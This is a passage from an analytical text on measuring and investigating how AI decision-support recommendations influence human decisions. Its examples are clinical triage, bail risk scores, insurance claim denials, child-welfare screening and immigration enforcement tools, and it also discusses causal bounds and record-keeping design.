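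A large weight does not mean that the decision changed. For example, a clinician might discharge patients when she puts the risk at 5% or less. If she starts at 10%, sees an AI estimate of 6% and adopts it, the weight is 1 but she still keeps the patient in. If she starts at 6%, sees an AI estimate of 2% and revises hers to 4.5%, the weight is under 0.4 but she now sends the patient home.

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial view, and it is unstable when the two are close. A clinician who starts at 10%, sees advice of 9% and ends at 5% has a weight of 5, which is not a sensible measure of how far they followed the advice.

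The weight of advice captures little when the choice is yes or no. It is 1 if a clinician who disagreed with the tool switches, 0 if she doesn't, and undefined if she agreed from the start. (Campagner and colleagues print the 1 and 0 the other way round, which fits a related measure, the weight of own estimate.) A clinician might choose discharge both before and after seeing the recommendation, but go from 60% to 95% sure and cancel the repeat blood test as a result. Her choices alone would show no influence, so the record should include her confidence before and after, even when her choice stays the same.

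### Measures that go beyond agreement

Campagner and colleagues propose measures for decisions that are either right or wrong. They classify each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer were correct, which gives eight patterns. "Right, wrong, wrong" means the person gave up a correct answer for the AI's mistake. "Wrong, right, wrong" means the person kept a mistake despite correct advice.

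They applied the measures to four studies in which clinicians answered, saw the AI's advice, and answered again:

- In the endoscopy study, 274 specialists and trainees looked for bowel lesions or scored the severity of disease in up to 90 short videos.
- In the X-ray study, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 images.
- In the ECG study, 21 medical professionals classified 20 heart tracings.
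- In the MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 scans.

The advice was right in 70% to 80% of cases. These samples add up to 314 people, although the paper's introduction gives 330.

| Measure | What it compares | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Changes | Cases in which the clinician changed their answer | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
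| Changes to the AI's answer | Cases in which the change produced agreement | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | Agreement with the AI after the advice minus agreement before it, both adjusted for chance | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias | Odds of giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by odds of keeping it | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | Odds of keeping a wrong answer against the AI's right one, divided by odds of switching | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

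In the endoscopy figures, 81 of every 100 final answers matched the AI's, but 74 of those already matched before the clinician saw its advice. The other 7 followed a change of mind. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in about 25 of every 100 cases, so they switched to its answer in a little over a quarter of them. Even those 7 switches may not all be due to the AI, because clinicians saw its marks on a second viewing of each video, and some might have spotted the lesion then without them.

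Averages also hide large differences between people. In the ECG study, novices who saw the bare advice changed their answer in 25% of cases, compared with 6% for experts. The influence index was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts.

An override can also be a response to the advice. In the X-ray study, the less confident orthopaedists changed their answers for the worse slightly more often than for the better, mainly by abandoning correct answers after the AI had given the same answers. Campagner and colleagues suggest that people who doubt their own answer may start to doubt an AI that gives the same answer, though with seven participants this is only a possibility. A log that recorded only "recommendation rejected" would make these people look independent of the AI, even though its advice may have led them to change their answers.

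The MRI radiologists rarely changed their minds. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often, and recommend telling them more about what the technology can do. Their reluctance seems more reasonable than this conclusion implies, because they were right 79% of the time alone and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. The influence index of zero should also be treated with caution, because the paper's breakdown of the same study gives every subgroup a positive value, between 0.03 and 0.18.

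The most ambitious measure is called appropriate influence. It starts with the share of cases, A, in which the clinician responded well to the advice. These include switching to a right answer and resisting a wrong one. They also include cases in which the clinician's answer stayed the same but their confidence moved the right way, up when both they and the AI were right and down when both were wrong. It then compares A with E, the share you would expect by chance:

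appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − E)

For endoscopy, A was 0.51 and the result was −0.05, which implies that E was about 0.53, so clinicians did slightly worse than chance. For MRI, A was 0.28 and the result was −0.59. This low score may partly reflect how confident the radiologists already were, because the measure counts a radiologist who was right and completely confident as a failure for not becoming more confident, which was impossible.

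These measures suit a hospital that wants to know how its staff use a tool. All of them need a baseline, and most also need the correct answer for every case. They describe groups, so estimating how far the advice changed a single decision requires further causal assumptions. Campagner and colleagues warn against generalising from their results because they made many comparisons without correcting for the chance findings this produces.

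### Whether committing first improves decisions

Asking people for their own judgement before they see an AI recommendation can change their decision as well as document it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment with trainee teachers that found the effect stated in the title. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, one of which was to ask for their own decision first. Taken together, the three reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

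Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help, and had some record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That looks more like attachment to a first answer than better judgement. Recording a provisional answer did not make the task take longer, though typing a reason for every patient in a busy emergency department probably would.

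In all the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from the MRI study whether committing first caused the radiologists' strong self-anchoring. They might have kept to their own judgement just as much if the advice had appeared immediately.

A baseline therefore gives much better evidence of influence, but whether it improves decisions depends on how good the tool is. If the tool is usually right and the staff are not, making them commit to a judgement before they see its advice could do harm. A hospital could limit the disruption by asking staff to record a baseline for a random one in ten patients. That would show how often the advice changes minds, but someone investigating a particular death or injury would probably have no baseline for that patient.

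### What timing can establish

Without a baseline, an investigator has to rely on traces of ordinary use. The time spent on each decision is the easiest of these to record, and a case at the health insurer Cigna shows how much it can establish. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors used it to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

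The average of 1.2 seconds per claim probably comes from dividing the time spent on batches by the number of claims in them. It doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor from the ProPublica report, who said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which is a fifth of a second per claim.

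The 1.2-second figure is still strong evidence that the doctors did not form their own view of each patient at that stage, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. Unless someone had reviewed the claims earlier, the doctor and the software cannot have reached the same conclusion independently.

The timing data bear directly on whether a doctor reviewed each Cigna claim, but they don't show what a doctor would have decided after reading the file. Careful review might have upheld some denials and reversed others, and someone would have to read the files to find out how many were wrong. Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company relied on an algorithm called PxDx instead of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna says that it uses technology to verify coding.

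A short approval time also means something different if the decision-maker did the thinking earlier. The triage clinician might have examined the patient for 20 minutes, written "home, see GP", and then approved the tool's recommendation in two seconds. An investigator who had only the two seconds would assume she had decided as quickly as the Cigna doctors. The record should therefore include when she opened the notes and the heart tracing, as well as how long the recommendation was on screen.

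### Opened information and edits

The order in which someone opened information is often more useful than how long they spent on it. If the clinician opened the heart tracing after the banner appeared and before she approved, she was probably checking the advice. If she opened only the banner, she did not check the advice against the tracing in that system, although she could have seen a paper copy.

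When the tool writes text, the person's edits are useful evidence of their judgement. A deleted sentence shows that the person read it and objected to it, but an unchanged sentence is as ambiguous as an accepted recommendation. The number of edits is a poor guide to their importance. Changing the single word "discharge" to "observe" reverses the decision, while a clinician can rewrite a whole paragraph without affecting what happens to the patient.

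Comparing texts works only if the record separates what the software wrote from what the person wrote. The UK Home Office has used a tool that recommended whether people on immigration bail should continue to wear GPS tags. In a freedom of information response quoted by Privacy International (2025), the Home Office said the tool also filled in parts of the review outcome form automatically. Someone reading a completed form later could easily mistake the software's words for the caseworker's reasons.

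### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends the next enforcement step to consider, such as preparing someone's removal from the UK. Privacy International, which campaigns against intrusive uses of data, reconstructed how IPIC works from training manuals and other documents that the Home Office released. Caseworkers must accept or reject each recommendation or, in some versions, put it on hold. They have to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one.

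The Home Office disputes that this amounts to pressure. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that staff consider every recommendation and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects", according to the ICO's 2024 decision notice. It also said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, and that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system.

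Even so, a rule like this can affect what caseworkers do, because writing an explanation takes effort, which is one of the components of presentation strength described earlier. In an invented example, caseworkers have serious doubts about 100 of 1,000 recommendations and mild doubts about another 50. They reject the 100 and explain why, but accept the 50 because that is quicker than putting a vague unease into words. The log then shows 90% acceptance, although caseworkers were content with only 85% of the recommendations.

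The evidence is also lopsided, with 100 written objections and 900 unexplained acceptances in the log. A manager could use the objections to fix the tool's rules, but would learn nothing about the 50 cases where someone had doubts that weren't strong enough to make them fill in the form. Someone challenging one of the 900 acceptances would learn no more from its record than from "user approved" in the triage log.

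A caseworker's unrecorded reasons get harder to reconstruct as time passes. According to Privacy International, the Home Office's data protection assessment suggests that the IPIC tool keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data. Staff can search for a person and see what the tool recommended, whether someone accepted it, and when that status changed. A reviewer who looked up an acceptance four years later would find neither the caseworker's reasons nor the data behind the recommendation, unless other Home Office systems still held them.

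IPIC also makes it hard to record a baseline judgement. Managers set up each working group around a particular kind of enforcement action, and its caseworkers receive cases that the tool has already recommended for that action. Caseworkers therefore know what the tool suggests when they open a file. To find out what they would have chosen alone, the Home Office would have to hide the recommendation from some of them and mix in cases that the tool had not recommended for that action.

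The simplest way to collect the same evidence about acceptances and rejections is to ask caseworkers for the same short explanation in both cases. If the Home Office did this for every case, many explanations would probably turn into stock phrases, like the "VIDE" that one platform entered as its facts. Asking for explanations of a random 5% of acceptances and 5% of rejections would produce fewer of them, but caseworkers might take more care over each one. A specific question, such as "Which fact in this file mattered most?", is harder to answer without opening the file.

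Nobody has shown that the explanation rule changed a particular immigration decision. Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, but gives no outcome for the complaint. In its 2024 freedom of information notice, the ICO accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations, but treated possible breaches of data protection law as a separate matter.

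The status of the GPS tagging tool is also disputed. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, but Privacy International points to a Home Office letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in someone's case. This dispute would be easier to resolve if every case file recorded whether the tool had been used.

### Asking people afterwards

A clinician who is asked whether the green banner changed her mind might answer honestly and still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked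 whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. Such an explanation is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A clinician asked why she discharged the patient will probably mention the normal pulse and mild pain, whether or not the banner persuaded her, because those are sensible reasons for a discharge.

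AI advice can have the same hidden effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side, yet many did not notice the assistant's bias. If asked where their opinion came from, many would presumably have said it was their own.

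After a bad outcome, the clinician also knows about the heart attack and may face a complaint. She could exaggerate the tool's part to share the blame, or play it down to avoid admitting that she followed the tool blindly. She may also misremember what she thought at 02:11 without intending to mislead anyone.

Written reasons are weak evidence of what caused the clinician's decision, because she had no better access to her own mind at 02:14 than she has now. But they are good evidence of other things an investigator needs to know. A note that the software locked at 02:14 can't have been shaped by knowledge of the heart attack. If it mentions the outstanding troponin test, she had not forgotten the test. If it reads "both troponins normal", she misunderstood the screen or the notes, and the investigator can look for what misled her.

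The wording of her reasons can also show where her information came from. Mentioning a fact that appeared only in the tool's explanation suggests that she read it. Mentioning a detail that she could have learned only by examining the patient, such as pain when pressing on the chest, suggests that she did more than copy the tool. Written reasons also give the patient something specific to challenge, because a doctor can check whether "pain on pressing, pulse normal" was a sound basis for discharge, regardless of how much the banner influenced her.

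## Inferring influence from the record

Even a full record of the triage case, with the screen, a locked baseline judgement and the clinician's written reasons, would describe only what happened that night. It would not include what she would have decided if the recommendation had been absent or presented less forcefully, which statisticians call a counterfactual.

For any patient whom the tool recommends discharging, there are four possibilities:

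- The clinician would discharge the patient with or without the recommendation.
- The clinician would keep the patient in with or without it.
- The clinician would discharge the patient only with the recommendation, so the advice sways her.
- The clinician would discharge the patient only without it, perhaps because she distrusts the tool.

The clinician in the triage case saw the recommendation and discharged the patient. Her record can't show whether the advice swayed her, because nobody can observe what she would have decided at 02:14 without the banner. A baseline judgement of "keep in" at 02:11 makes it more likely that the advice swayed her, but she might have changed her mind in those three minutes without it.

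Comparison cases show how often clinicians discharge similar patients when no recommendation appears. The advice probably made the difference if they rarely do, but probably didn't if they do so nearly as often as when it appears.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such comparisons can establish. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. In the triage case, this is the probability that the clinician would have kept the patient in without the recommendation, given that she saw it and discharged the patient.

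Let x mean that the clinician sees the recommendation, x′ that she doesn't, and y that she discharges the patient. P(y|x) is then the share of patients whom clinicians discharge when they see the recommendation. If chance decides who sees it, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two limits:

max(0, 1 − P(y|x′) / P(y|x)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(not y|x′) / P(y|x))

In an invented experiment, a hospital takes patients whom the tool would discharge, displays a strongly worded recommendation for a random half and hides it for the rest. Clinicians discharge 80% of patients with the recommendation and 50% without it. The limits follow from counting 100 typical patients:

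1. With the recommendation, clinicians discharge 80. Without it, they would discharge 50 and keep 50 in.
2. The advice must sway clinicians in at least 30 cases, the difference between 80 and 50. That is 37.5% of the 80 discharges.
3. It can't sway them in more than 50 cases, because they would keep only 50 patients in without it. That is 62.5% of the 80.

The upper limit is true only if the advice also stopped clinicians from discharging 20 patients they would otherwise have sent home. If the advice never has that effect, the lower limit of 37.5% is exact. That assumption is not always safe. In the X-ray study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, some orthopaedists abandoned correct answers after the AI had given the same ones.

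The same method works for presentation strength. Suppose clinicians see a mildly worded version for a third random group of patients and discharge 65% of them. Then between 15 and 35 of the 80 discharges after the strong wording would not have happened with the mild version. The probability that the strong wording was necessary for a discharge is therefore between 18.75% and 43.75%. A typical patient discharged after the strong wording would more likely than not have been discharged after the mild version too.

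An investigator therefore has to state what they are comparing the recommendation with, because comparing it with no advice gives a different answer from comparing it with milder advice. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the limits to causes with more than two versions, which would cover a question about strong advice, mild advice and no advice together.

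Tian and Pearl also explain a rule of thumb that courts have often used to hold a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. If it does, and nothing else explains the difference, the lower limit is above 50%, so the exposure was probably necessary for the harm. In the invented experiment, the discharge rate with the recommendation (80%) is only 1.6 times the rate without it (50%). To conclude that the recommendation was probably necessary, the investigator would need a rate below 40% without it.

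### What the calculation assumes

Whether a clinician sees the recommendation must be random, or close to it. If clinicians see it mainly for healthier patients, some of the extra discharges are due to the patients' health.

Both groups should also contain only cases in which the tool recommended discharge. The hospital therefore has to run the tool for every patient and log its output even when it hides the recommendation. Otherwise, nobody can tell which cases with a hidden recommendation belong in the comparison.

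Comparing decisions made with the recommendation shown and hidden requires that advice about one patient not affect decisions about another. This requirement can fail if clinicians learn the tool's patterns. A clinician who has seen 50 recommendations to discharge patients with a normal heart tracing may start discharging such patients even when the recommendation is hidden. The comparison then underestimates the tool's influence.

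The hardest assumption to check is that the case under investigation resembles the group. A range of 37.5% to 62.5% describes typical discharges after advice, but a novice on a busy night may depend on the tool far more than her colleagues. In the ECG study described earlier, novices who saw the bare advice changed their answers about four times as often as experts.

The limits are also estimates. With 200 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit runs from about 27% to 46%, and for the upper limit from about 54% to 73%. A cautious investigator should report the whole range from 27% to 73%.

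### Using more of the record to narrow the range

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that recorded characteristics of each case can narrow the limits. The baseline judgement is an obvious characteristic to use. Suppose the clinicians in both groups of the invented experiment first write down a baseline judgement, and half of these are "discharge" and half "keep in".

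| Baseline judgement | Discharge rate with the recommendation | Discharge rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discharge" | 98% | 95% | 3% to 5% |
| "Keep in" | 62% | 5% | 92% to 100% |

The discharge rates still average 80% and 50%, but the investigator can now say much more about a particular patient. The recommendation was almost certainly necessary for the discharge if the clinician first wrote "keep in", and almost certainly unnecessary if she first wrote "discharge". Across all discharges, the possible share that depended on the recommendation narrows to between 37.5% and 42%. These figures apply to clinicians who record a baseline, and recording one may itself change how they respond to advice.

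*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) takes a related approach, using partial knowledge of which factors affect which others to tighten the limits.

Records of ordinary use can also help if clinicians choose whether to open the tool. Suppose they open it for 100 of 200 patients and discharge 80 of them, and discharge 70 of the 100 patients for whom they don't open it. The experiment shows that without advice they would discharge half of the 200, or 100 patients. Since 70 of those are patients for whom they never opened the tool, only 30 can come from the other group. Clinicians actually discharged 80 from that group, so the advice changed their decision in at least 50 of those cases and at most 70. The probability of necessity is now between 62.5% and 87.5%.

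In this example, clinicians may be opening the tool when they are unsure, so it has more influence in those cases than the experiment alone suggests. Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example, an invented lawsuit over a death after taking a drug. A simple calculation from the drug trial puts the probability that the drug was necessary for the death at 12.5%, but combining the trial with records of people who chose the drug raises it to 100%. Both examples depend on the experiment and the ordinary records covering the same kind of people.

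### Withholding a risk score from judges

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing there, a judge can require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

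*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers withheld an algorithm's recommendation from the judge in some cases. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every one. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history. Otherwise, the judge decided without the printout. Only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

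The analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first 12 months. Judges granted signature bonds in 705 of the 948 cases with the PSA printout (about 74%) and 705 of the 943 cases without it (about 75%). Judging from these totals, the PSA appears to have had no influence.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation, including recommendations that judges never saw. Judges agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often when they had the printout (standard error 2.0). This difference didn't show in the totals because the printout shifted decisions in both directions. The last column of the table applies Tian and Pearl's limits to the published counts, without allowing for sampling error.

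| PSA recommendation | Judges who did the same without the printout | Judges who did the same with it | Probability that the printout was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) | 4% to 17% |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | 16% to 100% |

When a judge followed a recommendation for a signature bond, the printout was probably not decisive, because judges granted such bonds so often without it. For cash bail, the range is too wide to support a conclusion either way. Both ranges concern the whole printout, which also listed the person's criminal history, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the information. Albright was largely able to separate the two in Kentucky.

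Although judges' agreement with the AI recommendations increased, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in judges' ability to tell who would miss court or commit a new crime if released without cash bail.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The trial assigned defendants to groups at random and counted only each defendant's first arrest. In cases where the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it about 20% of the time when they weren't given the PSA and 28% when they were. These published percentages put the probability of necessity between 28% and 100%, whereas in Dane County it was at most 17%. Utah judges rarely released people without cash bail on their own, so the PSA could change more decisions. An investigator can't apply one court's figures to another,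 even when both use the same tool.

The two trials also left different records. Utah judges decided from an electronic file without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the police affidavits and the other material the judges saw. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about the person's job or family, which the researchers had no record of. Someone investigating a single Dane County decision therefore could not tell which other cases resembled it in those respects, though the missing information does not bias the comparison between randomly chosen groups.

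### The ethics of withholding advice

Withholding advice means some people face a serious decision that the advice might have improved. In Dane County, the judge always had the police officer's affidavit about the arrest, and Harvard University's ethics board approved the experiment.

Withholding the advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps. A risk score can make decisions worse as well as better, and a court that gives it to every judge without testing it first also exposes people to an unmeasured effect. The Dane County results suggest that judges without the printout made decisions that were no less accurate. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, so the justification has to rest on the uncertainty at the start.

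A hospital would have a much weaker case for hiding its triage tool's recommendations if earlier trials had already shown that the tool prevents missed heart attacks. It should also keep the facts behind a hidden recommendation visible. A clinician can still assess a patient without seeing the recommendation "discharge", but may send home someone who is having a heart attack if a raised troponin level is hidden too.

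The hospital could withhold less by delaying the recommendation until the clinician has entered a provisional decision, then displaying it before the patient leaves. It could also give every clinician the advice and compare strong with mild wording, though this would show only the effect of the wording. In either case, an independent committee should approve the plan and be able to stop the study early if one group of patients does worse.

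### Comparisons without an experiment

Ben-Michael and colleagues mention staggered roll-outs and score thresholds as two other sources of comparison. In a staggered roll-out, an organisation introduces a tool at different sites on different dates. Suppose a hospital's north site gets the triage tool in March and its south site in June. Between winter and spring, the discharge rate for comparable patients rises from 50% to 78% at the north site and from 52% to 56% at the south site. If the north site's rate would also have risen by 4 points without the tool, it would have reached 54%. The probability of necessity for a discharge there is then between 31% and 59%. The calculation fails if another change, such as a bed shortage, occurred only at the north site.

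A threshold comparison uses cases on either side of a cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants who scored 13 and 14 points. It works only if those cases are otherwise nearly alike.

Interface updates can also provide a comparison. If a new version stops ticking the discharge box in advance on 1 June, an investigator can compare decisions from the weeks before and after. The investigator needs a dated history of interface versions, and can't separate the effect of the interface change from that of a model update if the supplier made both on the same day. A fault that hides the banner for a few hours provides a small comparison group of cases without advice, as long as it affects all kinds of patients and the hospital logs when it began and ended.

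### The fault in Allegheny County

Sometimes a fault causes a system to display the wrong advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied such a fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They considered it a rare opportunity because researchers could not ethically run a randomised trial of wrong scores.

Hotline staff decide whether to screen a case in, so that a social worker investigates, or to screen it out. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child is likely to be removed from home or reported again. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the case. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

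The fault was that some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated the score as if those parts of the family's records were empty. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but a few differed by more than 12 points. Some of the differences came from changes over time in the information about the adults in a case.

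They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out cases that staff had no choice about:

- Staff screened in 66% of all the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of the cases marked mandatory by mistake.
- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others.
- Among cases that should have been marked mandatory, staff screened in about the same share however low the displayed score was.

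The later investigations suggest that these decisions were sensible. Of the cases that staff screened in with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose correct score was higher and in 15% of the rest. Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the family in the county's data system, which held the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed.

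Staff did not ignore the tool, though. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71% of such cases. If the two periods were otherwise alike, the tool was necessary for between 18% and 59% of those later decisions to screen in. But the overall share of cases screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it can. Screening in one family may have meant screening out another, so advice about one case could affect the decision in a different one, which Tian and Pearl's limits of 18% and 59% don't account for.

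The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, were more cautious in a later reanalysis, the revised *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that the errors caused by the fault were not random, since other details of a case partly predicted their size. Staff may have screened in cases with falsely low scores because those families were at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed.

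The reanalysis also contained only 41 cases marked mandatory by mistake. If the earlier figure of 57% comes from about that many cases, its margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, and staff might have followed mistaken marks as often as marks in general.

To measure the influence of a wrong mark, one must compare decisions on wrongly marked cases with decisions on similar unmarked ones. When Fogliato and colleagues did this, staff seemed to screen in more of the wrongly marked cases, and those they screened in were less likely to lead to services. The numbers were too small to be conclusive, but they suggest automation bias. Staff may have rejected wrong marks more often than correct ones and still followed some wrong marks on cases they would otherwise have screened out.

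Fogliato and colleagues also cite Bushway and colleagues (2012), who studied human errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when an error made the recommended sentence too short, but they tended to discount the recommendation when an error made the sentence too long. An investigator shouldn't assume that people who catch errors in one direction will also catch them in the other.

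The most important record in Allegheny County was the displayed score. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so running the tool again would not have shown what staff saw. If the county had kept only the recalculated scores, a reviewer might have blamed a worker for screening out a family with a score of 19 when the tool had displayed 8. The researchers also needed the decision in each case, whether the tool had marked it mandatory, what the later investigation found, and the data to recalculate the scores.

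The county's records did not include what each worker thought before seeing the score. The researchers could show that staff as a group did not follow wrong scores blindly, but not whether a particular worker had noticed an error or never relied on the score.

### Findings an investigator can state

An investigator usually has to write a conclusion about one decision from evidence of varying strength. A four-level scale of findings would keep the conclusion in line with the evidence.

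| Finding | What it claims | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The recommendation was visible to the decision-maker before the decision | A display log or screenshot, and a decision time from a matching clock |
| Consistent with influence | The decision fits what influence would produce, though it may have other causes | Proof of exposure, plus a sign of change, such as a different baseline judgement or a reason found only in the tool's explanation |
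| Probably decisive | Without the recommendation, or with a named milder version, the decision would more likely than not have been different | Comparison cases that resemble this one, with a lower limit above 50% after allowing for sampling error |
| Undeterminable | The evidence fits both influence and no influence, and does not favour either | A list of the records and comparisons the investigator looked for, and what was missing |

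If the record for the triage case contains only "recommendation issued" and "user approved", the investigator can't even establish that the user was shown the recommendation, and so can't determine whether it influenced the decision. A screenshot from 02:14 would establish that it was shown.

If the record included a locked baseline judgement of "keep in" from 02:11, the finding would rise to "consistent with influence". The report should then name any other explanation the record leaves open, such as a conversation with a colleague between 02:11 and 02:14. A large weight of advice would support the same finding but would not by itself raise it to "probably decisive".

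That requires comparison cases. In the invented experiment with baselines, clinicians who first wrote "keep in" discharged 62% of patients with the recommendation and 5% without it. With only 100 patients in each group, the lower limit is still above 80% after allowing for sampling error. If the clinician and her patient resemble those in the experiment, the investigator can conclude that the recommendation was probably decisive.

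Comparison cases can also support a finding that the recommendation was probably not decisive. The upper limit of 5% would support that finding if her baseline had been "discharge". It is a much stronger finding than "undeterminable", so a report should not use the two interchangeably. When the range includes 50%, as it does in the original experiment without baselines, the evidence does not justify a finding that the recommendation probably was or probably was not decisive.

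A finding that the recommendation was probably decisive applies only to the decision to discharge the patient. To establish that the advice also contributed to the harm from the heart attack, the investigator would need medical evidence that keeping the patient in hospital would have limited that harm.

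## Adding later evidence without rewriting the record

In the triage case, the first evidence that the discharge was a mistake was the troponin result, which the laboratory reported at 02:55. Many record systems would display that result in place of "pending". An investigator who opened the patient's record at 09:00 would then see a raised troponin beside a discharge approved at 02:14, and could easily conclude that the clinician had ignored it. The hospital needs a way to add the result without changing its account of what was known at 02:14.

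### When the evidence arrived

Suppose the patient left the building at 02:30 and her heart attack began at about 05:30. A piece of evidence shows different things about the tool, the clinician and the hospital depending on where it falls in that sequence.

Some evidence existed at the time of the decision but was never shown on screen. For example, an abnormal heart tracing from 2024 might have been stored in an archive that the triage tool couldn't read. The omission counts mainly against the hospital, which decided what to connect to the tool, and against the supplier if it didn't mention this limitation in its instructions. It counts against the clinician only if a careful colleague would have searched the archive.

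Some evidence arrives after the approval but before the decision takes effect. For example, a nurse might note at 02:20 that the chest pain has come back, while the patient is still in the department. The note doesn't make the earlier recommendation any worse, because the tool didn't have that information when it ran, though a better-designed tool might have run again. An investigator would want to know whether the clinician heard about the pain in time to stop the discharge, and whether the hospital's software passed the note on to her.

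The troponin result came after the patient had left. Nobody can fault the clinician for ignoring a result that didn't exist at 02:14, though it is fair to ask why she didn't wait for a test she knew was outstanding. From 02:55 there was also a new decision to make, whether to call the patient back, and the hospital was responsible for making sure somebody made it. The discharge had taken effect, but a phone call could have reversed it for another two and a half hours.

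The heart attack is the eventual outcome. By itself it is weak evidence about this recommendation or this decision, but a hospital that never collects outcomes can't tell whether its tool is getting worse.

### Two times for every fact

For each fact, a bitemporal record stores when it was true and when someone entered it. Users never edit or delete an entry. To correct one, the software adds a new entry and marks the old one as superseded. *Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) illustrates the difference between when a fact was true and when it was recorded with two questions about a customer called Martin. The first is where he lived on 1 July 1999, and the second is where the company thought he had lived on that date when it sent him a bill on 12 August.

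For the triage patient, the entries for 3 March 2026 might look like this:

| Troponin | True at | Entered | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result pending | 02:05 | 02:05 | 02:55 |
| 96 ng/L, raised | 02:05 | 02:55 | 07:40 |
| 69 ng/L, raised | 02:05 | 07:40 | |

All three entries concern the sample the nurse took at 02:05. A technician typed 96 by mistake, and the laboratory later corrected it to 69, which is still well above normal. An investigator who looks up what the record showed at 02:14 will find "pending", while the entry for 03:00 is 96 and the entry for today is 69. If a doctor had decided at 03:00 whether to call the patient back, a reviewer would have to judge that decision by the incorrect 96, because it was the only figure the doctor could have seen.

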